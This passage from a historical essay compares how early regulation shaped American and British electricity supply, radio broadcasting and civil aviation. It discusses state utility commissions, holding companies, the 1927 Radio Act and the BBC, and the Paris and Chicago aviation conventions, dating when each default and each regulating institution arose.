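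Wisconsin's law was more important as a model. Commons drafted it soon after working on the Federation's study. It let the state regulate rates and service, made existing franchises open-ended, and controlled the shares and bonds that companies could issue. A new utility also needed a certificate showing that the public required its service. New York turned its commission into a broader Public Service Commission in the same year.

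Other states followed quickly, helped by the example of the railway commissions. By 1915, 33 commissions had authority over electricity, including the District of Columbia's. By 1920, about three-quarters of the states had one. The financial panic of 1907 had made it harder for cities to borrow for their own plants.

Companies did well at first. In 1917 commissions around the country approved about 90% of requests for rate increases, although wartime inflation gave companies a good reason to ask. Two years later Insull complained that regulation in Illinois had reached a crisis because of pressure to cut rates simply for the sake of cutting them. He had helped to create the commissions but could not count on them to do what he wanted.

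### Why did states take over regulation?

Troesken sets out three main explanations for state regulation. The public-interest explanation is that states stepped in because competition wasted money on duplicate equipment and ended in monopoly. The private-interest explanation is that companies wanted state commissions to escape tougher city councils. The third is that a state commission could reassure both companies and customers about their investments. Once a company has laid its cables, it can't move them, so a city council can force its prices below the level that would have justified laying them. Customers who have paid to wire their homes face a similar risk if the company raises its prices.

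Troesken's own evidence from Chicago's gas industry supports the private-interest account. Gas had sold for $1.00 per thousand cubic feet since 1897, and the courts had blocked the city's attempt to cut the price to 75 cents. In 1905 the state gave the city council power over gas rates, and the next year the price fell to 85 cents. The companies then lobbied for state regulation, which Illinois introduced in 1913.

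In 1978, the economist Gregg Jarrell tested the public-interest account of electricity regulation, which holds that states regulated to stop monopolies from overcharging. If that were right, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. Bradley reports that Jarrell found the opposite. In 1912, prices in the states that went on to regulate early were 46% lower than in those that regulated later, and output was 23% higher. By 1917, with commissions in place, prices and profits had risen in the early states and output had fallen.

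This counts against the public-interest account but doesn't rule out the third one. Councils might have held prices so low that nobody wanted to build, in which case higher prices were needed to pay for new plants. The economic historians William Hausman and John Neufeld emphasised the industry's need for capital, and Neufeld found in 2008 that states with more generating capacity per person, and so more investment at risk, regulated earlier. Christopher Knittel found earlier regulation in states with capacity shortages, according to *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem.

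Later investment should distinguish between the two explanations. Companies should have built more if commissions protected investors from hostile councils, but could have charged more, sold less and built less if they had captured their regulators. Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson examined capacity from 1902 to 1937 and found that state regulation was associated with slower investment, even after they accounted for a state's existing capacity.

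Lyon and Wilson's result supports the capture explanation, although the data are limited and some of the missing investment could have been wasteful duplication. Jarrell's work makes duplication less likely, because he found many cases of a city letting in a competitor without getting duplicate equipment. Companies may well have wanted protection for their investments and received it, but the evidence that customers got more power plants in return is weak.

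It is harder to show that city ownership would have been better. Hausman and Neufeld found in 1991 that city plants had been significantly more efficient than private ones before state rate regulation. Bradley doubts this because he can't see what would have caused it, which is a weak reason to dismiss a measurement. But a 1932 study found that city plants charged substantially more than private companies of similar size, once it corrected for the taxes cities did not pay. Neither study settles how a large city would have done with its own plant, because nearly all the city plants were small.

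### Holding companies

The commissions could regulate a local power company but usually not the holding company that owned it. A holding company's main business is owning shares in other companies. Many electricity holding companies grew out of deals in which equipment makers and engineering firms accepted shares from power companies that were short of cash. By 1929 holding companies controlled the producers of more than 82% of the electricity that private utilities generated, and the three largest groups accounted for over 45%.

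They could do this with little money. Suppose a power company has $100 million of plant, paid for with $80 million of bonds and $20 million of voting shares. A holding company can control it with about half the shares, costing $10 million. If the holding company also raises 80% of its money from bonds, it has $2 million of voting shares, and a second holding company can control it with $1 million. If the second holding company does the same, somebody with $100,000 can control the whole $100 million.

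The same structure magnifies losses. If the power company earns $6 million and pays 6% on its bonds, it has $1.2 million left for its shareholders. The first holding company gets half of this, $600,000, and owes $480,000 on its own bonds. If the power company's earnings then fall by 10%, the holding company's share drops to $300,000 and it can't pay its bondholders.

Holding companies also sold engineering and management services to the companies they controlled. A local company could count the fees for these services as operating expenses, so customers paid them through the rate formula. A state commission had little power to find out what the services cost to provide when the seller was in another state.

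State commissions could not regulate sales of power across state lines either. When Rhode Island's commission raised the price that a company in Providence charged one in Massachusetts, the Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that only Congress could regulate the sale. The Court had left a very similar gap in railway regulation in 1886.

The Federal Trade Commission began a long investigation of the holding companies in 1928. But the decisive event was the collapse of Insull's group, which by then had companies in some thirty states. Its main holding companies went into receivership in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. Insull left for Greece. After he returned in 1934, juries acquitted him of fraud and other charges.

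Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935, despite lobbying so intense that the Senate investigated it. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new federal regulator of financial markets. The Commission could limit each group to one connected system and remove the upper layers of the pyramids. A companion law gave another federal agency authority over wholesale electricity sales between states. Most of the large groups refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1938, and the court did not uphold the Commission's power to break them up until 1946.

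The local companies had mostly kept supplying power while the holding companies that owned them went bankrupt, so Congress could break up the ownership pyramids without interfering with the power stations. This is probably one reason the correction worked despite coming so late.

### The British Act of 1882

Britain legislated much earlier, passing the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882, a few weeks before Pearl Street opened. Many politicians were unhappy with the private gas and water monopolies and did not want another. Under the Act, a company could get permission to supply an area, but after 21 years the local authority could buy it out. The authority would pay only the value of the equipment on that date, and nothing for the business the company had built up.

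This was an attempt to keep a decision reversible, as Collingridge would later recommend, and it had the drawback that Croy warned of. Investors had 21 years to earn back their money, and a company nearing the end of its term had little reason to buy new equipment. Companies abandoned most of the early schemes. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and building picked up soon afterwards.

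Electrical engineers blamed the Act for Britain's slow start, and many writers have repeated the charge. Bradley also holds that Britain fell behind technologically because it ended competition decades before the United States did. The economic historians Ian Byatt and Leslie Hannah put more weight on cheap gas, expensive and unreliable early electrical equipment, and the recent collapse of a speculative boom in electric-lighting shares. The equipment was also much better by 1888, so the longer period didn't necessarily cause the recovery. But Byatt thought that fixing the terms at the start was a serious drawback when the technology was changing so fast.

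The Act may have done more lasting damage by tying electricity supply to local government boundaries. In his 1983 history, Hughes compared London with Chicago and Berlin. In Chicago, Insull's company grew to cover the whole city, and politics mostly adapted to it. In Berlin, the city and a private company shared control through a contract that gave the city part of the revenue and the right to buy the business, which it did in 1915. In London, local authorities guarded their independence, and Parliament repeatedly failed to agree on a larger system. Around the time of the First World War, Greater London had about 65 electricity suppliers, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. Parliament began to correct this in 1926 by creating a national board to build a grid and standardise the frequency.

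An early law can therefore leave a bad default of its own, but the British Act's early date does not fully explain the default it left. Berlin's contract dated from 1884, only two years after the Act, and the company and the city could later enlarge the area it covered.

### The four dates

For American electric power, the four dates are:

- first public use: 1879 for street lighting, and 1882 for Edison's central station in New York;
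- the setting of the main default, private monopolies with exclusive territories and state-approved rates: between 1907 and about 1915;
- the first dedicated institution: 1887, in Massachusetts;
- the first institution with power to change the default: 1907 for rates within a state, counting Wisconsin's commission as the first with clearly sufficient powers, and 1935 for holding companies.

Railway regulators arrived after the companies had settled into a way of doing business. The electricity commissions came early enough to shape the industry, and they helped create its default structure because exclusive territories depended on them. Insull, who headed the largest electric company in Chicago, saw most clearly that this structure was still a choice. Farmers, factory owners and city governments could also see some of the alternatives, but Insull had a worked-out proposal and the money to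 promote it.

The other options partly survived. The number of city systems peaked at 3,083 in 1923. Holding companies then bought many of them, and about 1,900 were left in 1931. Schneiberg (2007), in *What's on the path?*, argues that such survivors gave later reformers organisations and ideas to build on, including for the cooperatives that became a large part of the American economy. Roughly seventy years after the states began protecting utilities from factories that sold their spare power, Congress required utilities in 1978 to buy electricity from plants that produced both heat and power.

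## Radio broadcasting: two countries, two choices

Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920 and in Britain two years later, with much the same equipment. By the mid-1930s, two commercial networks that sold advertising accounted for most American broadcasting. In Britain, a single public corporation ran all the stations, carried no advertising, and got its money from a licence fee that people with radios had to pay.

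Both countries had the same technology, so it can't explain this difference. They differed in other ways, including size, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. But they faced the same physical limit. If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, listeners can't hear either properly. Somebody has to decide who may use which frequency, and that decision can also settle who owns radio and how they pay for it.

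### Hoover's missing authority

From 1912, anyone who operated a transmitter in the United States needed a licence from the Commerce Department. Congress had written that law for messages from one point to another, such as those between ships, before anyone was broadcasting to the public. Then, in 1922, more than 500 broadcasting stations opened. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, held conferences with the industry between 1922 and 1925 and tried to keep order largely by agreement. He said that radio was probably the only American industry that unanimously wanted the government to regulate it.

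The law gave Hoover little power over radio stations. In 1921 he refused a licence because the station would have interfered with existing ones, and the courts held that he had no right to refuse. He tried again in 1925, restricting a station owned by the Zenith company to two hours on Thursday nights (Hazlett, 1987, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). In 1926 a federal court ruled that he could not assign wavelengths or hours either. Hoover did not appeal, and he stopped regulating. Two hundred new stations started up, total transmitting power rose by 75%, and few stations respected the frequencies of others (McChesney, 1991, *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*).

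Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927. It set up a Federal Radio Commission, at first for only one year, to grant licences to the stations that best served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Nobody could claim to own a frequency. McChesney describes the Act as emergency legislation that Congress passed with almost no discussion of what kind of broadcasting the country should have. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, quote long exchanges from the hearings about the danger of a radio monopoly. Both accounts can be right, since members of Congress talked at length about who might control radio but much less about how to pay for it.

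### The reallocation of 1928

The new commission asked three of its members, all with close ties to commercial broadcasting, to redraw the frequency map. They worked out their plan in unpublicised meetings with broadcasters and radio engineers, many of whom worked for the broadcasters. The commission issued the plan as General Order 40 in August 1928. It gave almost every station a new frequency and power level. Of the 90 channels, 40 went to powerful stations that each had a channel to themselves nationwide. The other 600 or so stations shared the remaining 50 at much lower power, and neighbouring stations often took turns on the same frequency.

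Licences lasted three months, after which anyone could challenge a station for its frequency. The commission usually divided the hours between the rivals and gave most of them to the station it thought more deserving, which tended to have more money and better equipment. A college station that lost hours found it harder to raise funds, which weakened it for the next challenge. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, except that the advantage came from a regulator's decisions rather than users' choices.

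The commission defended its approach in an annual report, arguing that commercial stations served the general public because they had to broadcast what listeners wanted to make a profit. It called stations run by colleges, churches and similar groups "propaganda" stations because they wanted to spread a particular point of view, though it said it did not mean the word as an insult. There were too few channels for every such group to have one, so the commission advised them to broadcast through commercial stations.

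In 1927 the two national networks, NBC and CBS, together had 44 affiliated stations, or 6.4% of the total. By 1931 they had 30% of stations, and nearly 70% of American broadcasting when hours on the air and transmitting power are also counted. The number of non-profit stations fell from about 200 in 1927 to less than a third of that in 1933, and by 1934 they accounted for only 2% of broadcast time. Some of this decline would probably have happened under any regulator, because many non-profit stations had closed before the commission existed. But the commission sped up the decline and made it hard to reverse.

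### Who saw that advertising was a choice

In the early 1920s, most people in American radio knew that nobody had settled how to pay for broadcasting. *Debating Mass Communication During the Rise and Fall of Broadcasting* (Willihnganz, 1994) describes several proposals. Some hoped that philanthropists would endow stations, and others wanted local governments to support stations as they did schools and libraries. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* held a contest for the best plan and gave first prize to a tax on radio sets. David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), who later fought for NBC's dominance, wanted the makers of radio sets to finance a national non-profit network. Hoover warned his first conference against letting advertising drown out everything useful that radio could do.

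But hardly anyone expected broadcasting itself to make money. Companies ran stations to publicise their main business or to give people a reason to buy a radio. As late as 1929, industry analysts thought that few if any private stations were profitable. People could therefore discuss the alternatives quite freely, but they had little reason to fight for any of them. National advertising took off only in 1928, and by 1934 it was worth $72 million a year. Organised opposition appeared after the reallocation, when the networks already had a lot to lose. Collingridge's dilemma played out in less than ten years with American radio, compared with decades for cars.

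The opposition was broad. In 1930 nine educational organisations formed the National Committee on Education by Radio, with a five-year grant of $200,000 from a private fund. A union station in Chicago and a Catholic station in New York, both struggling to keep their frequencies, joined the campaign, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and some newspapers that were losing business to radio. Lee DeForest, whose inventions had helped make broadcasting possible, said he was ashamed of what it had become. Many of the reformers' allies in Congress were Midwestern Republicans, so the campaign was not simply one of the left.

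They argued that a network dependent on advertisers would keep unpopular opinions off the air, and that this was censorship even if no government was involved. They didn't ask Congress to abolish commercial radio. A bill before Congress from 1931 to 1933 would have reserved 15% of channels for non-profit stations. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed an amendment to reserve 25%. The amendment would also have let those stations sell enough airtime to support themselves, so it threatened the networks' control of radio more than it threatened advertising. The Senate rejected it on 15 May by 42 votes to 23.

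The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) but kept almost all of the 1927 rules. Congress asked the FCC to consider whether to reserve channels. The FCC held hearings that autumn and recommended against doing so the following January.

McChesney gives several reasons for the reformers' defeat. Their groups rarely coordinated, while the broadcasters had one of the most effective trade associations in the country. Politicians needed airtime, which the broadcasters controlled. Newspapers gave the debate little space and mostly favoured the existing system, and the networks encouraged newspaper owners to buy or affiliate with stations. The industry spent heavily to present commercial radio as the only truly American kind and treated even modest proposals as plans to destroy private broadcasting. The reformers had to use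 much of their energy just to persuade people that the public had a right to choose. Frost (1937), in *Is American Radio Democratic*, complained that people were so fascinated by radio that they paid little attention to who controlled it.

McChesney sympathises with the reformers, but some of his best evidence of public discontent comes from the other side. *Business Week* warned in 1932 that a "revolt of listeners" was threatening radio, and the broadcasters' trade paper admitted that resentment of advertising was widespread. This doesn't show that most listeners wanted more educational programmes. Robert Sproul, president of the University of California, granted in 1934 that they might well be satisfied with what they heard, but said that twelve years of the same kind of broadcasting had taught them to want it.

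Canada shows that a country could still change course at this stage. It had had private stations for about a decade when its parliament, following an official inquiry, created a public broadcaster in 1932. American reformers also asked for an independent inquiry, but Congress never granted one. Canada's private broadcasters were also smaller and had less political influence than American ones, which probably made the change easier.

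### Hazlett's objection

The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks the United States had another option, which was to treat frequencies as property. In November 1926 an Illinois court heard a dispute between the *Chicago Tribune*'s station and a newcomer called Oak Leaves, which had moved to a nearby frequency. The court ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because the *Tribune*'s station had been using its frequency for longer. The judge was applying a homesteading principle, by which someone who occupies and uses an unclaimed resource acquires a right to it. A market was also developing, since the Commerce Department would usually transfer a station's licence to its buyer.

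According to Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, Congress passed the Radio Act to pre-empt these rights. Established broadcasters got protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over broadcasters. In his 1987 paper, he separates two tasks that the Act combined. The first is defining which frequencies people can use, where and when, so that stations don't interfere with one another, and the second is deciding who gets them. A government has to make sure somebody does the first, but it can leave the second to a market. He compares the view that it can't to believing that the government must own or license every house to keep intruders out of your backyard.

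Moss and Fein accept that Congress knew about the property option but think it had an honest reason to reject it. Representative Luther Johnson said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, someone could start new ones, but if it bought the main radio stations, there would be no frequencies left for anybody else. Senator Robert Howell introduced a bill that year to force claims of ownership into the open "now, and not 25 years from now", while radio was still new. Congress also banned foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein point out that established owners had no financial reason to want this ban, since it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

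Hazlett seems right that the government could have stopped interference without choosing the broadcasters. It is less clear that the courts had found a workable system. *Oak Leaves* was one local court's decision, and Congress passed a law three months later, so nobody found out whether other courts would agree or how they would handle hundreds of overlapping claims.

Moss and Fein's evidence about motives consists mostly of speeches, and the results were very different from what the speakers said they wanted. Four years after Congress acted to prevent concentrated control, two companies controlled most of the audience's choices. Hazlett (2014) points out in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act* that Congress then re-enacted the whole law. Congress had seen how the commission used its powers and could have changed them, so it is hard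 to argue that the outcome was just a mistake, although by 1934 the networks had far more influence over Congress than they had in 1927.

Property rights might have served some non-profit stations better than the public-interest test did. A college that owned its frequency would not have risked losing its hours to a commercial challenger every three months. Many colleges would probably have sold their frequencies, but they would at least have been paid. However, the networks could have bought as many stations as they could afford, which is the danger Johnson described.

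### Britain's public corporation

The British government already had the power that Hoover lacked. The Post Office had taken control of the telegraphs under an Act of 1869, and an Act of 1904 required anyone using wireless equipment to get the Post Office's permission, which it was free to refuse. In 1922 many manufacturers asked to start broadcasting so that they could sell radio sets. A Post Office official had attended Hoover's first conference and seen how crowded the American airwaves were becoming.

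The Post Office did not want to choose between the manufacturers, so it pressed them to form a single company. That company, the British Broadcasting Company, began broadcasting in November 1922. It was privately owned, but the government limited its dividends. Its money came from a share of the licence fee and from a payment on each radio set.

The government then set up two committees on the future of broadcasting. The first, under Frederick Sykes, reported in 1923 and advised against depending on advertising. Its report includes the argument that the government, not private companies, should control a service of such public importance. The second, under the Earl of Crawford, recommended in 1926 that a public corporation take over. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) replaced the company on 1 January 1927, under a royal charter that made it a trustee for the national interest. The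 manufacturers had little reason to resist, because they got their investment back and could go on selling radios. The government had one company to replace, while the United States had around 700 stations by then.

In Britain, the BBC had a monopoly on broadcasting. Coase (1950), in *British Broadcasting*, follows the public debate over the monopoly from 1926 onwards and describes how commercial stations developed abroad. In the 1930s, some of these stations broadcast popular programmes to British audiences, which suggests that many listeners wanted something the BBC did not offer.

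### Constitutive choices

In *The Creation of the Media*, the sociologist Paul Starr (2004) argues that political decisions shaped modern communications as much as inventions did. The most important of these decisions, which he calls constitutive choices, determine how people will use a new technology and how the media, the state and the market will relate to each other, and they set the framework for later decisions. Neem (2004) explains in *A Review of Paul Starr’s The Creation of the Media* that Starr's main evidence is a comparison of Europeans and Americans, who had the same printing presses, telegraphs, telephones and radios but organised them in fundamentally different ways.

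The media scholar Seth Ashley attributes the difference between American and British radio to what each country already understood by the "public interest" and to the order in which events happened (*The Closing of the Ether*, 2013). *The Sociology of Media System Structure* (Ashley, 2014) traces these ideas of the public interest further back. In the United States, the phrase came from the state commissions that oversaw railways and other utilities, and by the 1920s many officials assumed that a well-run private industry served the public by serving consumers. In Britain, dissatisfaction with private gas, water and railway companies had led the state to take a larger role, and the public corporation was an established model by the late nineteenth century.

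Ashley openly prefers the British system. His explanation doesn't depend on that preference, but it makes the outcome look more settled in advance than it was. Before 1920, Britain had decided that the state would control access to the airwaves, and the United States had decided to leave communications mostly to private companies, but neither had decided how to pay for programmes. A private company ran British radio for its first four years, and Sarnoff's plan for a non-profit network would have fitted American traditions of private ownership. Earlier institutions mainly determined who could make the choice and how many established stations they would have to deal with.

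### The four dates

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1920 | 1922, after experiments from 1920 |
| Setting of the main default | 1928: commercial networks that sell advertising | 1922: one national service that listeners pay for |
| First dedicated institution | 1927: Federal Radio Commission | 1922: British Broadcasting Company, or 1927 if only a public body counts |
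| First institution with power to change the default | 1927: Federal Radio Commission | 1904: the Post Office |

Both countries had an institution with enough power before the default was in place. The American commission could still have protected non-profit radio, but it used its power to strengthen the commercial stations.

Both defaults lasted for decades and carried over to television. Britain had no commercial television until 1955 and no legal commercial radio on land until 1973. Congress did not let the FCC auction licences until 1993, and even then it excluded radio and television stations, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. The American reformers got part of what they wanted in 1945, when the FCC reserved channels for educational stations on the new FM band, where few commercial broadcasters had yet invested.

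## Civil aviation: rules written before mass air travel

American radio had hundreds of stations before it had a regulator with real power over them. By contrast, governments agreed on the main international rules for civil aviation in October 1919, when regular international flights were only a few months old. Airlines probably carried no more than a few thousand people that year. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) counted 4.7 billion passengers on scheduled services in 2024, and many of the rules for those flights go back to the 1919 treaty.

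### The conference of 1910

In 1908 at least ten German balloons reportedly landed in France, carrying more than 26 people, most of them German officers. The next year the French pilot Louis Blériot flew across the Channel to Dover without permission or identity papers. France invited other European governments to discuss the matter, and 19 states met in Paris in 1910. Their delegates drafted 55 articles on subjects including registration, airworthiness certificates and traffic rules.

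ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910* explains that the conference broke down over whether a state had to treat foreign aircraft the same as its own. The French and German delegations wanted wide freedom to fly. The British delegation, led by an admiral, wanted each state to control the air above it. The legal scholar Francis Lyall thinks the conference came close to agreement, but no government ratified the draft. In 1911 Parliament gave the British government power to close its airspace to foreign aircraft, and many other European countries passed similar laws.

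The failure did little immediate harm, because there was hardly any air travel to regulate. A German company that flew Zeppelin airships sold about 10,000 tickets between 1910 and 1914, mostly for pleasure trips. The first scheduled aeroplane service crossed Tampa Bay in Florida for four months in 1914 and carried about 1,200 people, usually one per flight. The draft also proved useful later, as ICAO notes that the 1919 convention closely resembles it and in places uses the same wording.

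### The Paris Convention of 1919

The peace conference after the First World War produced the new convention. A commission of twelve countries held its first working session in March 1919, and 27 states signed the convention on 13 October (ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention*).

The first article settled the argument of 1910 in Britain's favour, giving every state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. The rest of the convention made it practical to cross borders anyway. Each aircraft had to be registered in one state and took that state's nationality, much as a ship does. That state certified the aircraft as fit to fly and its crew as competent, and the other members accepted its certificates. In peacetime, members let one another's civil aircraft pass over their territory, although they could close certain areas for military reasons or public safety.

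The war had made this easier to agree on. Britain had been very hostile to a convention in 1910, but in 1917 it set up a committee to plan for civil aviation after the war. Four years of military flying had also shown governments why they might want to control their own airspace, so few still argued for an open sky.

Aircraft also needed common rules more urgently than most machines did. Without them, a pilot flying from London to Paris might have needed two sets of certificates and had to learn two sets of signals. Railways had a similar problem where track gauges changed, but in aviation governments could agree on common rules before companies had invested much in incompatible systems.

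Finally, states gained a lot by joining and gave up little. The U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) printed the convention's text a month before the signing. Under that text, aircraft from non-member countries could not fly over members' territory without special temporary permission. Members could still reserve domestic routes for their own airlines, and an international airway over a country required its consent. The convention therefore did not require governments to share out the business of flying, which was worth very little in 1919.

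### Rules that could change

The convention created an International Commission for Air Navigation, which began work in July 1922. Changes to the main articles needed each state's formal approval, but the commission could amend most of the technical detail, set out in annexes, by a three-quarters vote. Amendments took effect once the commission notified the members. This made the early rules easy to correct, as Collingridge later recommended.

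The voting system favoured the big powers. The United States, Britain with its empire, France, Italy and Japan each got the same number of votes, just enough for the five together to outvote all the other members. With twenty other members, for example, each of the five would have had 5 votes, for a total of 25 against the others' 20. Amending an annex would have taken 34 of the 45 votes, so the five would still have needed the support of nine other states.

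Some countries refused to join because of the unequal votes and the ban on non-members' aircraft. The members later amended both rules, and from 1933 each state had one vote. The United States stayed out partly because of the commission's link to the League of Nations. Germany, the Soviet Union and China stayed out too, although ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism* reports that they applied most of the convention's principles. By 1940 the convention was in force for 33 of the world's roughly fifty sovereign states. The commission had a permanent staff of 28 in 1939.

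Other early rules were harder to correct. A treaty signed at Warsaw in 1929 limited an airline's liability to about $10,000 per passenger, according to ICAO's *Building on a Strong Foundation*. The limit protected a fragile industry from ruin after a single crash. Governments agreed to double it in 1955, but they did not adopt a replacement for the whole treaty until 1999, long after that danger had passed.

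### Chicago in 1944

By 1944 the Allies expected to win the war, and the United States invited more than fifty governments to Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. Fifty-two states attended. The Soviet Union recalled its delegation mid-journey and did not join the resulting convention until 1970.

The delegates made quick progress on technical rules. They kept the principle of national sovereignty and drafted twelve annexes, building on the work of the older commission. Commercial rights were much harder to agree on. ICAO's *1944* describes proposals that ranged from largely unregulated competition to international control of all air services. The Americans wanted airlines to decide how often to fly, while the British wanted an authority to share out the traffic. *The Legal Impacts of COVID-19 in the Travel, Tourism and Hospitality Industry* attributes the British position to fear that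 American airlines would swamp Britain's own, because American factories were building large bombers and transport planes that they could easily turn into airliners.

The dispute was over the "freedoms of the air". The first two are the rights to fly over a country and to land there for fuel or repairs. The next three involve paying passengers. A British airline needs the third to take people from London to New York, the fourth to bring people from New York to London, and the fifth to pick up passengers in New York and take them on to Mexico City.

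Roosevelt and Churchill exchanged telegrams but could not break the deadlock. The conference therefore put the freedoms into two optional agreements, one covering the first two and the other covering all five. It also recommended a standard form for deals between pairs of countries. Both leaders considered the convention a failure because it had not settled routes and market shares.

The rest of the plan went ahead. A provisional organisation began in 1945, and ICAO replaced it on 4 April 1947, once 26 states had ratified the convention. The old commission transferred its assets and some of its staff. The world's airlines carried about 9 million passengers in 1945 and 21 million in 1947. The industry was no longer tiny, but it was still less than half a percent of its present size.

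ICAO can't force a state to follow its standards. A state that departs from one has to notify the organisation, and other states may then refuse to recognise its certificates. The threat of losing access to foreign airports provides much of the pressure to comply that would otherwise have to come from a world regulator. This arrangement is weaker than the one the United States proposed for nuclear energy in 1946, and probably easier to accept for that reason.

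### Deals between pairs of countries

The gap on commercial rights did not last long. The U.S. Department of State's *Air Transport Agreement Between the United States of America and Portugal* (1945) already refers to Chicago's standard form. Two months later, in February 1946, Britain and the United States met in Bermuda and reached the agreement that most others copied.

The two governments compromised on the issues they had failed to settle at Chicago. Britain got fare controls. Airlines normally agreed on fares through their trade association, and both governments then had to approve them. The United States got freedom over the number of flights. Airlines were to match their capacity mainly to the traffic between their own country and the final destination, but no authority set a quota in advance (UK Foreign Office, *Final Act of the Civil Aviation Conference*, 1946). In his statement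 on the deal, President Truman said that many countries had a genuine fear of rate wars (Truman Library, 1946).

The clause on airline ownership has been especially hard to change. It let either government withdraw an airline's rights if nationals of the two countries did not own and control it. Agreements around the world adopted similar clauses, typically requiring owners from the airline's own country. An airline bought by foreigners may therefore lose its routes to many countries at once, even if its own government welcomes the sale. A government that wants to relax the rule has to persuade its partners to relax it too. A Southern railway that wanted to change its gauge alone faced the same difficulty.

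Governments have loosened other parts of the system. In 1992 the United States began signing "open skies" agreements, which let airlines choose their own routes and fares. These agreements came almost half a century after the Chicago Convention, while the organisation that the convention created for technical rules was working within three years.

### American law

The United States was slower to regulate flying at home. Until 1926, anyone could build an aeroplane, fly it and sell rides without a federal licence. Many pilots used cheap planes left over from the First World War, and crashes were common.

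Manufacturers wanted federal rules because crashes frightened away customers. Insurers wanted inspections because they had little other way to tell a safe aircraft from a dangerous one. Opponents distrusted federal interference or preferred to leave regulation to the states. In 1925 President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation, and it recommended federal regulation.

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate accidents. Hoover lost his power to regulate radio in the same year. The Act came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight and 12 years after the Tampa service, but before many people flew. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926.

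By 1938 traffic had passed a million passengers a year, and airlines wanted protection from one another. The Civil Aeronautics Act of that year created an authority to control fares and decide which airlines could fly each route. Its successor, the Civil Aeronautics Board, admitted no new airline to the group of major carriers over the next forty years. Like Insull's electric companies, the established airlines had accepted regulation, and it sheltered them from competition. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

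### What crashes changed

No single major airline disaster prompted the Paris Convention or the 1926 Act. Accidents mattered more later, once there was an institution to strengthen.

In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The federal Bureau of Air Commerce investigated and found that the airline had broken safety rules. A Senate committee blamed the bureau itself, whose radio beacons had been unreliable. The quarrel showed that a regulator should not be the only judge of its own part in an accident. The 1938 Act created a separate safety board, but President Roosevelt abolished it two years later and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules.

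On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They had left Los Angeles three minutes apart. A controller knew that both were at 21,000 feet and were due to cross the same line at the same minute. But they were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other and controllers had no duty to warn them.

American airlines were carrying more than 40 million passengers a year by then, and officials already knew that the system was inadequate. In February, four months before the collision, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a new one. In 1957 Congress provided more money and set up a board to modernise air traffic control. After military jets hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act in August. The Act created the Federal Aviation Agency, which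 took over safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board and controlled the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. The collisions seem to have created the political pressure for a reform that specialists had already begun to design.

Engineers also learned things from crashes that nobody had known. In 1954 two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, metal fatigue split the cabin at the corner of an opening. Other manufacturers could use this result in their own designs.

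Investigations work this well only if people are willing to explain what happened. A 1934 amendment to American law required the government to publish its findings on fatal accidents, but kept those reports out of lawsuits. In 1951 ICAO adopted international rules on investigation, which now make prevention the sole purpose of an inquiry and leave blame to the courts. In 1974 Congress made the American investigators fully independent of the agencies they might have to criticise.

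### Did regulation make flying safer?

In 1930 nearly 30 passengers died on American airlines for every 100 million passenger-miles. By the 1950s the figure was about one. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that passenger deaths worldwide fell from one for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Regulation was not the only reason flying became safer. Jet engines fail less often than piston engines, and pressurised cabins let aircraft fly above much of the bad weather. Airlines and manufacturers also wanted to avoid crashes because crashes drove customers away. American flying kept getting safer after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, so its safety evidently did not depend on those controls. But this is little evidence about the effect of safety rules, because Congress kept them.

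Differences between countries are more informative. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in 2018–22 was more than thirty times higher in the group of countries with the worst records than in the group with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft models, so better aircraft can't explain the whole gap. Government supervision may explain some of it, but so may richer airlines, better airports and more experienced crews.

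Regulation probably helped by spreading ground-proximity alarms, which warn pilots who are about to fly into terrain. A few airlines had already installed them when a jet hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974. Regulators then required them on all large American airliners, including those of airlines that might otherwise have waited, and this type of crash became much rarer. No country has run a large airline industry without safety regulation, so nobody can measure how much of the overall decline in crashes would have happened without it.

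### The four dates

| | International flights | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1919, for regular services | 1914 |
| Setting of the main default | 1919: national control of airspace, with shared technical rules | 1926: federal licences for pilots and aircraft |
| First dedicated institution | 1922: International Commission for Air Navigation | 1926: the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch |
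| First institution with power to change the default | 1922, for technical rules only | 1926 for licences, 1958 for airspace shared with the military |

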